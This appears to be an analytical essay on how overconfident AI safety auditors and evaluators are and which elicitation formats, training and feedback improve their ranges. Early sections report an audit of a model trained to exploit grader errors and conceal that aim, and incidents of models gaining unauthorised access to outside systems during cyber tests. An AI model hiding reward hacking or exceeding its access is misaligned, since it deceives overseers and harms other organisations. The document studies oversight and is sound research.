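In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. Three of four auditing teams identified this aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

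The number of successful teams doesn't show how sure each team was. It is also a very rough guide to auditors' success rate, since the Wilson interval for three out of four runs from 30% to 95%. If all four teams had been 90% sure of their answers, one wrong answer would be weak evidence that they were too sure, because four independent answers that are each 90% likely to be right will include at least one wrong answer 34% of the time. The teams' answers also weren't fully independent, because they all examined the same model.

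The exercise also included no unflawed models, so it can't show how much to trust an auditor who finds nothing wrong. Suppose auditors find 75% of hidden flaws and never raise a false alarm. If half of all models have a flaw, 20% of the models they clear will have one. If only one model in 20 has a flaw, the figure is 1.3%. The right level of confidence therefore depends partly on how common flaws are, which an auditor of a new kind of model has to guess.

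Real audits can fail because people search in the wrong place. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The zero-failure bound doesn't protect against this kind of mistake because it applies only to the material searched.

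Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the wider search worked, because a search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four only about 6% of the time. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that reliably finds them could still miss incidents of a different kind.

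### A survey with one box for every low probability

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the model couldn't yet automate research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

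That makes the survey a poor basis for calling a risk very low. It also can't show whether the employees were too sure, because they all answered about the same event.

Five of the 16 originally gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or changed their minds on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and the other 15 participants all ended up below 50%. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. It would not have contacted an employee who had chosen "unlikely" after misreading the question.

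METR also doubted that the employees were calibrated, citing its 2025 trial with software developers. It especially doubted that they could judge how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools. The trial is a good reason to distrust the employees' best guesses, but it isn't evidence that their ranges would be too narrow. METR suggested adding an answer such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

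METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence. By then the model had been in public use for months, with no credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

### How far do experts agree?

Disagreement between experts can limit how sure they should be even when nobody knows the right answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

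If the experts' choices were always right, a typical human judge would be right 77% of the time. If they were only as reliable as the judge's own, and the two people made independent mistakes, the judge would be right about 87% of the time. Two such people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

If experts share some mistakes, the true figure is lower, because they can agree and still be wrong. So an expert who was 95% sure of each choice would probably be overconfident, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether any expert was that sure.

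Experts don't agree closely about research ideas in general either. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields on qualities such as novelty and importance, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.57. At that correlation, knowing one expert's score should narrow the likely range of another's by only about 18%, since √(1 − 0.57²) is 0.82. The experts agreed least on whether an idea was sound, which an auditor also has to judge about a safety argument.

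Confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy when people judge arguments between AI systems. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' accuracy hardly varied with their confidence, and that the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The 369 judges were members of the public. They rated their confidence from one to seven, so their ratings can't be compared directly with the percentage they got right. Each judged a debate about one of four detective stories, and accuracy ranged from 29% on the hardest story to 72% on the easiest. Four stories are too few to establish how well confidence tracks accuracy in general, let alone among professional auditors.

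### Words instead of numbers

Published safety assessments usually express confidence in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) The report supports this conclusion with four claims, two of which rate such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

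How strongly those claims support "very unlikely" depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and the evidence for each "unlikely" claim would on its own lower this to 20%, and for each "somewhat unlikely" claim to 40%. Each "unlikely" claim then multiplies the odds by 1/4, and each "somewhat unlikely" claim by 2/3. If the evidence for all four claims is independent, the odds fall to 1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36, a probability of about 3%. If all four claims rest on the same observations, the probability falls only to 20%. An author who treats overlapping evidence as independent will be too sure, and a reader can't detect this from the wording alone.

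In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support "very low". A year without a catastrophe would fit either rating, so it wouldn't show which was more accurate.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

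That last reservation matters a lot because a review that often misses high risk is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a review would conclude that the risk is low 95% of the time when it really is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still put it at about 16% after reading a review that concludes it is low. Jurkovic and colleagues said how little they trusted the methods, which gave readers a reason not to treat agreement as strong evidence, but without numbers readers have to guess how far to discount it.

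An evaluator's confidence can depend on events outside the audit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### "Cannot rule out"

Evaluators sometimes report what they can't rule out, which is easy to mistake for a probability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. But it thought the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

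These statements are compatible because, although the tasks were too easy to establish a limit, METR could also consider the trend across earlier models, the mistakes it saw Mythos 5 make, and some information from Anthropic. An evaluator can truthfully write "we cannot rule it out" whether they think the chance is 1% or 60%, and no later event will prove them wrong.

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability was once the outcome is known. It squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose four of 20 models turn out to have a dangerous ability. An auditor who gave every model a 20% chance gets an average score of 0.16, while one who gave every model 5% gets 0.18. An auditor who wrote "cannot rule out" for every model can't be scored, because the phrase doesn't give a probability.

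Anthropic left its uncertainty out of its public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August 2026, it said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version, which METR read, that gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

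METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. If that figure had a standard error of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance, but probably not by enough to justify the public wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration. It also found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

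METR's own estimate is hard to score too. By October 2026, most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. If 1.3 to 3 is a 90% range, METR was fairly sure that progress had sped up. If it is a 50% range, and the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve, the 90% range runs from about 0.7, which would be a slowdown, to 5.5.

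METR's main benchmark analysis estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

People outside the company can't easily check these judgements. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that readers can't judge evaluators who publish only an overall verdict. Publishing more evidence would help readers assess an evaluator's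 reasoning, but they would also need a record of the evaluator's probabilities or ranges to compare with later outcomes and check calibration.

### How to measure auditors' overprecision

An auditing exercise would be a good way to collect such a record. The organisers could prepare 40 models, each with a 50% chance of having a planted flaw. They should tell the auditors this probability, because auditors who assumed that flaws were rare would look miscalibrated even if they interpreted the evidence perfectly.

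For each model, every auditor would state the probability of a flaw and give 90% ranges for five quantities. One could be the share of 10,000 unseen prompts on which the model misbehaves. Another could be the number of hours a new red team will need to break a safeguard, with a rule agreed in advance for what happens if the team runs out of time. The organisers should ask for equal-tailed ranges so they can use the interval score to reward honest answers.

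Auditors should answer once before they examine the model and again when they finish, before they see any results or discuss their answers with colleagues. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether an audit narrows people's ranges more than it reduces their errors, and so lowers their coverage.

The participants should be professional red-teamers and auditors, both from AI companies and from outside evaluators. Ideally, whole teams would participate as part of their normal work, since volunteers may be unusually comfortable with probabilities. A comparison group of engineers with no auditing experience should answer the same questions, because the study of financial auditors lacked such a group.

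The number of outcomes needed depends on how large the problem is. With each rule in the table, the researchers would have a less than 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a calibrated group's coverage was too low.

| True coverage of the 90% ranges | Separate outcomes | Misses needed to conclude that coverage is too low | Chance of detecting the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 or more | 83% |
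| 70% | 25 | 6 or more | 81% |
| 80% | 90 | 15 or more | 82% |

If hits and misses on the same model have a correlation of 0.3, one auditor's 200 ranges, five for each of 40 models, carry about as much information as 91 independent ranges, which is just enough to detect coverage of 80%. Adding auditors would show how much people differ, but would add much less information about the group's coverage, because they would all be predicting the same outcomes. The models should also differ in their developers and training methods, so that one surprise is less likely to affect them all.

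The researchers should also record whether each outcome was above or below the range, to help separate misplaced ranges from narrow ones.

Training 40 models for this purpose would be expensive, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Evaluators could gather evidence more cheaply by writing down ranges during their ordinary work. For instance, after Anthropic's first scan, its investigators could have given a 90% range for how many more incidents a wider search would find, then compared it with the actual number, which was one.

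## Which ways of asking produce better ranges?

The way an organisation asks its evaluators for ranges can change coverage a lot, even when the people and the subject stay the same. The table shows the question Ana would get in each of six formats when forecasting a model's score on a set of hazardous tasks.

| Format | Question | Answers per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Single range | Which two scores are you 90% sure the result will lie between? | 2 |
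| Separate bounds | Which score are you 95% sure the result will exceed? Which are you 95% sure it will stay below? | 2 |
| Three points | The same two questions, plus the score that the result is equally likely to be above or below | 3 |
| Adjusted range | How likely is the result to lie between 50 and 70? (The range then grows or shrinks until the answer is 90%.) | 1 per round |
| Four steps | What are the lowest and highest realistic scores, and your best guess? How sure are you that the range contains the result? | 4 |
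| Bins | How likely is each band of scores, from 0–10 up to 90–100? | 10 |

### Splitting up the question

Asking for each bound separately raised coverage from 39% to 57% in the experiment with 80% ranges that Dorst and Mandelkern cite. Separate bounds ought to give the same range as a single question, since leaving 5% on each side, for example, leaves 90% in the middle. Soll and Klayman tested both formats and the three-point version, which also improved calibration. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, explain that the answers to separate questions may contain different errors, almost as if they came from different people.

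The gain from separate bounds isn't reliable. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead in several formats. Separate bounds gave 90% ranges that averaged 33°F wide, compared with 24°F for single ranges, but both contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. Part of the extra width came from eight people whose very extreme bounds raised the average but could add at most one hit each.

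Organisers can also split a forecast by date. Park and Budescu describe an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which business students gave 90% ranges for three financial indicators three months ahead. Those who first gave ranges for one and two months ahead gave wider ranges for the third month. An AI survey could ask about March and June before asking about December. Wider ranges are a change in the right direction for people whose ranges are usually too narrow, though they don't prove better coverage.

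### Judging a range instead of producing one

Someone who can't produce a good 90% range may still be able to judge one, as the naive sampling model predicts. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence was "almost abolished" when people estimated the probability that a range contained the answer instead of producing the range.

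An organisation usually needs a range with a particular probability of containing the answer, so Winman and colleagues turned this finding into a procedure. A computer proposes a range around a starting value, which can come from the forecaster, another person or chance. The forecaster estimates the probability that the range contains the answer, and the computer widens the range if the estimate is below 90% or narrows it if the estimate is above 90%. Suppose the computer proposes 50 to 70 and Ana gives it a 55% chance. The computer widens the range to 40 to 80, which she gives 84%, and then to 30 to 90, which she gives 96%. It then narrows the range to 35 to 85, she gives that 90%, and the procedure stops.

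According to Haran and colleagues, ranges from this procedure were less overprecise than ranges people produced directly. But when the same people went back to producing ranges directly, they were as overprecise as before. An organisation that adopts the procedure would therefore have to use it every time, rather than as training.

The four-step format also lets people judge the probability of a range, but they choose the range themselves. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists. The experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the limits would contain the true value, with no set level such as 80% or 90% to aim for.

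Ranges given at different confidence levels need converting to the same level before they can be compared. If Ana is 60% confident in a range of 50 to 70, and her belief follows a bell curve centred on 60, her 80% range is about 1.5 times as wide, or 45 to 75. Across three small studies of 21, 24 and 34 experts, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. Under the bell-curve assumption, those ranges needed to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 80%, a much smaller correction than the finance chiefs needed.

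That comparison mixes different experts and different questions. Two of the three studies provide a better test because they also used a format that asked for the limits at a set confidence level. The four-step format did better by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing. Still, the format requires only two more answers than a single range, and these are some of the few results from experts working in their own fields.

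*More-Or-Less Elicitation* asks people to compare values instead of estimating them. A computer offers a series of comparisons and keeps every value that the person's choices haven't ruled out. For example, someone who is certain that a score will be closer to 40 than to 90 has ruled out everything above 65. In four experiments against eight other formats, this method greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses. However, it needs special software, and an evaluator may find it harder to explain where the final range came from.

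### A probability for every bin

Haran and colleagues proposed a format called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. It divides all possible outcomes into bins, and the forecaster gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. The idea is that people can't overlook an outcome if they have to give it a probability, even zero.

Suppose Ana, who gave 50 to 70 as her 90% range, now fills in ten bins for the same model's score.

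| Score | Ana's probability | Part included in the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0% | None |
| 10–20 | 0% | None |
| 20–30 | 2% | None |
| 30–40 | 6% | Upper half (3%) |
| 40–50 | 17% | All |
| 50–60 | 30% | All |
| 60–70 | 25% | All |
| 70–80 | 12% | All |
| 80–90 | 6% | Lower half (3%) |
| 90–100 | 2% | None |

To calculate the 90% range, Haran and colleagues start with the most likely bin and add neighbouring bins as long as the total stays at or below 90%. For Ana, they would start with 50–60 and add 60–70, 40–50 and 70–80, which brings the total to 84%. The next bin on each side has 6%. Adding the whole of either one would make the range lopsided for no reason, so when two neighbours are tied, they take an equal part of both. Ana's range needs another 6 percentage points, so they would take half of each bin, which gives a range of 35 to 85.

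That is the same as Ben's range, and two and a half times as wide as the one she gave directly. Across her bins, she put only 55% on a score between 50 and 70, and 8% on a score of 80 or more, the level that the developer treats as dangerous. Her original range implied about 0.05% for a score that high, if her belief followed a bell curve. The same ten answers can also produce other ranges, such as a 50% range of 50 to 68, with a quarter of her probability on each side. That is almost the range she originally gave as 90%.

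The rule gives approximately the shortest range, so it won't always give the equal-tailed one that the interval score rewards. On a new and very hard test, a forecaster might put 60% on a score of 0–10, 25% on 10–20, 10% on 20–30 and 5% on 30–40. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the rule gives a 90% range of 0 to 25, while the equal-tailed range is about 1 to 30. An organisation that scores its forecasters with the interval score should use the equal-tailed range.

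### The experiments behind the bins

In the Pittsburgh experiment, the same 103 people also filled in nine temperature bins. The table shows that comparison and two later ones. All the ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| What people estimated | Single range | Range calculated from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature | 29% | 74% |
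| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

Everyone was forecasting almost the same event, so the 88% is weaker evidence of nearly perfect calibration than it appears. Temperatures on the forecast days were all between 67°F and 73°F, and an unusual cold spell could have made most of the ranges miss. Participants also used all the formats, in a random order that the researchers didn't record. If filling in bins makes people's later ranges wider, some of the single ranges in this experiment were wider as a result.

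The second experiment gave the bins and the single range to different people. Coverage was much lower for the single range, but only 24 people gave one, and seven of those ranges contained the temperature. The 95% Wilson interval for their coverage is 15% to 49%. Even the top of that interval is well below the 74% coverage for the 92 people who used bins, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

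A list of bins might also give people a hint that a request for a single range doesn't. Somebody who sees temperature bins running from below 40°F to above 110°F could reasonably assume that the researchers consider those values plausible. To address this, the researchers told everyone in the third experiment that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999. They also asked about 16 presidents, so the result didn't depend on a single outcome. The 334 participants gave single ranges for eight presidents and filled in bins for the other eight.

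In this comparison, the strongest of the three, coverage rose by 23 percentage points but was still 13 points too low. The ranges from bins were 36 years wide on average, twice as wide as the single ranges. Their midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so the bins seem to have helped by widening people's ranges, not by improving their best guesses.

Overprecision also remained among the participants studied by Soll and colleagues and in US economists' long-range forecasts, although both groups used bins.

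Haran and colleagues also claimed that filling in bins changes how people think about later estimates. In the third experiment, people who started with single ranges made them 15.6 years wide on average, compared with 20.8 years for people who had already filled in bins for other presidents. This carry-over is noticeable, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap between the first group's single ranges and the 36-year ranges from bins.

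Haran studied the carry-over further in a doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*. People saw 100 numbers, then either gave a range meant to contain 90% of them or estimated the percentage in each of ten bins. Practice with bins improved later ranges even when the second set of numbers had nothing in common with the first. But the benefit disappeared when the first set was very varied, or when people saw the numbers for a very short or very long time. Haran suggests that bins help later estimates when they make people notice a conflict between what they know and what the form asks. If that is right, an organisation can't count on carry-over from one forecasting exercise to the next.

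### Wider ranges from people who are no less sure

The experiments with bins compared a range people stated with a range researchers calculated from other answers. A difference could mean that bins make people less sure, or only that the calculation produces wider ranges. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, separated these possibilities in ten preregistered studies. Participants gave a best guess, and some also filled in bins. Everyone then answered the same questions about their confidence in the guess.

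Filling in the bins usually made people more confident, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to make them less confident. In the second study, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Compared with fans who only gave a guess, those who filled in bins put the chance that their guess was within 5 points of the result about 4 percentage points higher, and they rated their confidence 0.58 higher on a nine-point scale.

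Nine of the ten studies included a comparison group that gave only a best guess. The bins significantly raised confidence ratings in seven of these. In one of the other two, the increase fell just short of significance, and in the other there was no clear effect. The remaining study compared bins only with single ranges and found no significant difference. The pattern held for sports results and for guesses about other people's preferences, such as the share who prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas, and it held whether people filled in the bins before or after guessing.

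The bins raised people's confidence without improving their guesses, and people were too confident to begin with. Participants in the football study gave their guesses an average 60.5% chance of being close enough, but only 37.7% were. The increase from the bins is small next to that 23-point gap, so bins probably don't make overconfidence much worse, but they don't appear to reduce it either.

Hu and Simmons also calculated 90% ranges from the bins in several studies. In most of those studies, the calculated ranges were wider than the ones people gave directly, as Haran and colleagues had found. So the same exercise can both widen the calculated range and make people surer of their best guess.

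Suppose another forecaster, Dan, is certain that the model will score between 50 and 70, with every score in between equally likely. His 90% range is 51 to 69. The form then shows him ten bins, and leaving eight of them empty feels careless, so he puts 3% in each of the eight and 38% in each of the two between 50 and 70. Those two bins now contain only 76%, so the calculated 90% range has to extend far into the other bins to cover the remaining 14 percentage points. It runs from about 27 to 93, nearly four times as wide as the range he believes.

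Dan hasn't become less sure. The completed form shows him two tall bars and eight tiny ones, which may convince him that his guess was good. Hu and Simmons found that most participants put more than half of their probability on the three bins closest to their guess, and that those who put more there were also more confident.

Two of the studies suggest that people pad their answers as Dan did. Some participants first marked every bin that could possibly contain the result, then gave probabilities. Between 62% and 65% of them gave some probability to bins they hadn't marked. They may have been sincere, since someone might use "possible" to mean "reasonably likely" or change their mind on a second look. Still, this result makes it risky to assume that small probabilities, such as 3%, are always considered judgements.

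Marking the possible bins without giving probabilities didn't raise confidence in those two studies, and slightly lowered people's ratings in an earlier one. So dividing up the probability seems to be what makes people surer. Other exercises meant to lower confidence didn't help. People who gave a second-best and third-best guess became more confident in their first, and rating how surprised they would be by each outcome didn't change people's confidence much.

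Hu and Simmons tried to replicate the carry-over in a separate study and couldn't. Haran had also found the effect only some of the time, so there is little reason to expect evaluators who practise with bins to give better ranges afterwards.

There are still reasons not to dismiss the bins. Hu and Simmons asked mostly about confidence that a guess was nearly right, which depends on the middle of a person's belief, while a 90% range depends on its edges. A person could become surer of the middle and also take the extremes more seriously. Their participants were also online volunteers, not experts, and confidence rose most on the first prediction and less on later ones. In one of the five sports studies, but not the other four, the bins had a weaker effect on people who knew more about the sport.

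Beliefs about sports scores may also be unusually concentrated. In exploratory follow-ups, people who became more confident often said the bins made the alternatives look implausible, while many who became less confident said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered. A forecaster who has no idea whether a new model will score 20% or 90% might react more like the people who became less confident. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI forecasts.

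### Using only the calculated range

An organisation that uses only the range calculated from Dan's bins may not care what he believes. The padding can then be useful, because it corrects his overprecision without his noticing. Suppose scores actually follow a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 15.2 points. Dan's honest range of 51 to 69 would get an average interval score of about 122, and the calculated range of 27 to 93 would get about 70 (lower is better).

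If the standard deviation is 6.1 points instead, the honest range scores about 26 and the calculated one about 67, which is worse because the padding hides what a good forecaster knows. The bins add width whether or not the person needs it, so an organisation should record coverage and interval scores before deciding that the wider ranges are better.

The organisation also shouldn't take the width as a sign that Dan has doubts. His reported range reaches 93, but when he decides which safeguards to test or advises colleagues in a meeting, he will presumably act on his belief that the score can't exceed 70. In the football study, participants could also bet a small bonus on their guess being close. Their willingness to bet had a correlation of 0.28 with their stated confidence and −0.11 with the width of the range from their bins. Some of that difference is to be expected, because the bet was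 about the middle of their belief, but it suggests that a wide range on a form is a poor guide to how cautiously someone will behave.

The design of the form also affects the result. Dan's answers imply a 6% chance of a score above 80 because he put 3% in each of the two bins above 80. If the form had a single bin for 80–100, he might have put 3% in it, halving the apparent danger.

Bin size had a different effect in Haran and colleagues' Washington experiment, where the same temperatures were split into ten bins for some people and twenty for others. On average, people with twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them, and people with ten gave some to 4.2. Those with twenty used more bins, but not twice as many, so their ranges were narrower. By contrast, people with 10-degree bins gave ranges about 33°F wide whether the scale covered 100 degrees or 200. Anyone who compares this year's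 ranges with last year's should therefore check that the bins were the same size.

A simple precaution is to ask about the important threshold separately and in the same words every time. Before Dan sees any bins, the organisation can ask him how likely the model is to score 80 or more. If he says 0% but later assigns 6% to the bins covering those scores, somebody should ask him which number he would act on.

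The bins also take more time, since a 20-question survey with ten bins per question needs 200 probabilities. Single ranges would need 40 numbers and the four-step format 80. Haran and colleagues consider their method too slow for many everyday estimates and recommend it when the consequences are large. An evaluator could use it for the few forecasts that determine whether a model is released, and use the four-step format for the rest.

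### Formats in AI forecasting

AI forecasting exercises have used several formats. Carlini and the AI Digest used single ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for values at several percentiles, which is a longer version of the separate-bounds format. Hypermind and Metaculus collect whole distributions.

None of these exercises appears to have randomly assigned forecasters to different formats. Comparing their results can't show which format works better, because the people, questions and years also differed. At face value, the simple ranges in the AI Digest survey did better than Hypermind's full distributions, the opposite of what one would expect from the laboratory studies. But Hypermind limited how wide a distribution could be, which prevented some forecasters from expressing as much doubt as the format should have allowed.

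A survey of AI forecasts could test formats with little extra effort by randomly giving each participant a single range, the four-step format or bins. All the groups would face the same outcomes, so one surprising result wouldn't automatically favour one format. If single ranges had 77% coverage on a question, as they did across the AI Digest survey, about 230 people per format would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 87%. More questions would still be necessary, because wide ranges look best in a year full of surprises. Every group should also give the probability of crossing the same threshold, to show whether a format changes what people believe or only the range it produces.

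## Do training, feedback, pooling and statistical correction help?

Besides changing the question, an organisation can train the people who answer it, prompt them to think about what they might be missing, pool several people's ranges, or widen the ranges afterwards. Most tests of these remedies used general-knowledge questions. Only pooling has been tested much on predictions about AI, with mixed results.

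### Training with quick feedback

Alpert and Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, for 98% ranges on ten quantities. They then gave the students a long report on how often their ranges had missed, urged them to widen their ranges, and asked about ten new quantities. Coverage rose from 61% to 77% in two groups combined, and from 79% to 91% in another group. If errors follow a bell curve, the first two groups' ranges would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach 98% coverage before the feedback, and 1.9 times as wide after it. One round of feedback therefore removed a good part of the overprecision but left much of it.

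More rounds of feedback don't seem to add much. Pickhardt and Wallace gave two groups feedback after every session for five or six sessions, and in the last session 20% and 24% of the correct answers still fell outside their 98% ranges. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put people through 11 sessions of 200 questions, and nearly all the improvement came after the first feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. People may have learned little more than to state slightly lower confidence.

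A test on professionals points the same way. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. Participants answer general-knowledge questions, see their results, and learn a few techniques, including the equivalent bet. Suppose Ana's 90% range for a model's score is 50 to 70. She asks herself whether she would rather win $1,000 if the score is below 70 or spin a wheel with a 95% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she raises the upper end of her range until she has no preference, then adjusts the lower end in the same way.

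The analysts' tests before and after the course were about the populations of large cities, a subject the course hadn't trained them on. Kelly and Mandel's averages and test statistics imply that coverage of the analysts' 90% ranges rose from just under 40% to just over 70%. But the analysts were already underconfident on true-or-false questions about the same cities, and the course made them more underconfident. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made people less sure of everything, without making them better at telling when to be sure.

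That is still useful to a team whose ranges are far too narrow, but it could harm a team that is already close to calibrated, as the participants in the AI Digest survey were. The study also had no untrained comparison group. Most analysts took the second test within five days of finishing the course, so nobody knows how long the gain lasts.

Other results on feedback are mixed:

- Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found that less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced overconfidence in 153 students' football forecasts.
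- Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no improvement, even among people who saw a score after every answer and heard after each block how over- or underconfident they had been.
- Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence, while teaching them about the subject increased it.

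Stone and Opel's result is a warning to anyone who hopes that briefing evaluators on the latest models will also fix their ranges.

Training that took less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. This is some of the best evidence that training can improve real predictions. But Brier scores also improve when people get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the gain doesn't show how much the same training would improve a 90% range.

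### When the answers come slowly

Weather forecasters are the usual example of what feedback can do. Murphy and Winkler asked some of them for ranges that had a 75% chance of containing the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, the ranges contained 73% and 79% of the outcomes. Forecasters like these make predictions repeatedly and find out the next day whether they were right.

Job experience isn't enough, though. Staël von Holstein asked another group to forecast temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead. The part of their combined forecasts that should have contained 72% of the outcomes contained only 50%. Repeated feedback also did little for an expert who predicted attendance at 175 cinema showings over more than a year. The expert learned the result each time, but the 50% ranges contained only 37% of the outcomes, and the only signs of improvement came in the first few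 days.

An AI evaluation team might see ten outcomes in a year. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time will still get nine or ten hits out of ten about 15% of the time, and will conclude that nothing is wrong. Even a hundred outcomes can be too few to reveal the problem. In early simulations, a person who said 80% when the right figure was 70%, and 20% when it was 35%, could look perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test up to half the time.

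Slow feedback also gives people time to forget what they predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students for the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later recalled their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events that happened and understated those for events that didn't. A team that relies on memory would overrate its past forecasts, so it needs to write each one down with a date.

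A more basic problem arises when the events being forecast share a cause. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who get no feedback between answers can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. If one new model raised every benchmark score in a year, feedback on that year's forecasts would mostly reflect that one surprise.

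A team can give its forecasters calibration training on results that it already has but they haven't seen, such as last month's unpublished scores. The forecasters can then get feedback the same afternoon, on questions much closer to their real work than trivia such as the population of Toronto. This is easy to try, but nobody appears to have published a test of calibration training on AI predictions, so the team should hold back some results to check whether the training worked.

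### Listing reasons and unknowns

Some prompts reduce overconfidence without feedback. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to answer two-choice questions, first normally and then after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. Average overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. About two-thirds of that drop came from more correct answers and a third from lower confidence.

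The exercise took about three minutes per question, so a second experiment used a shorter version. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each.

| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

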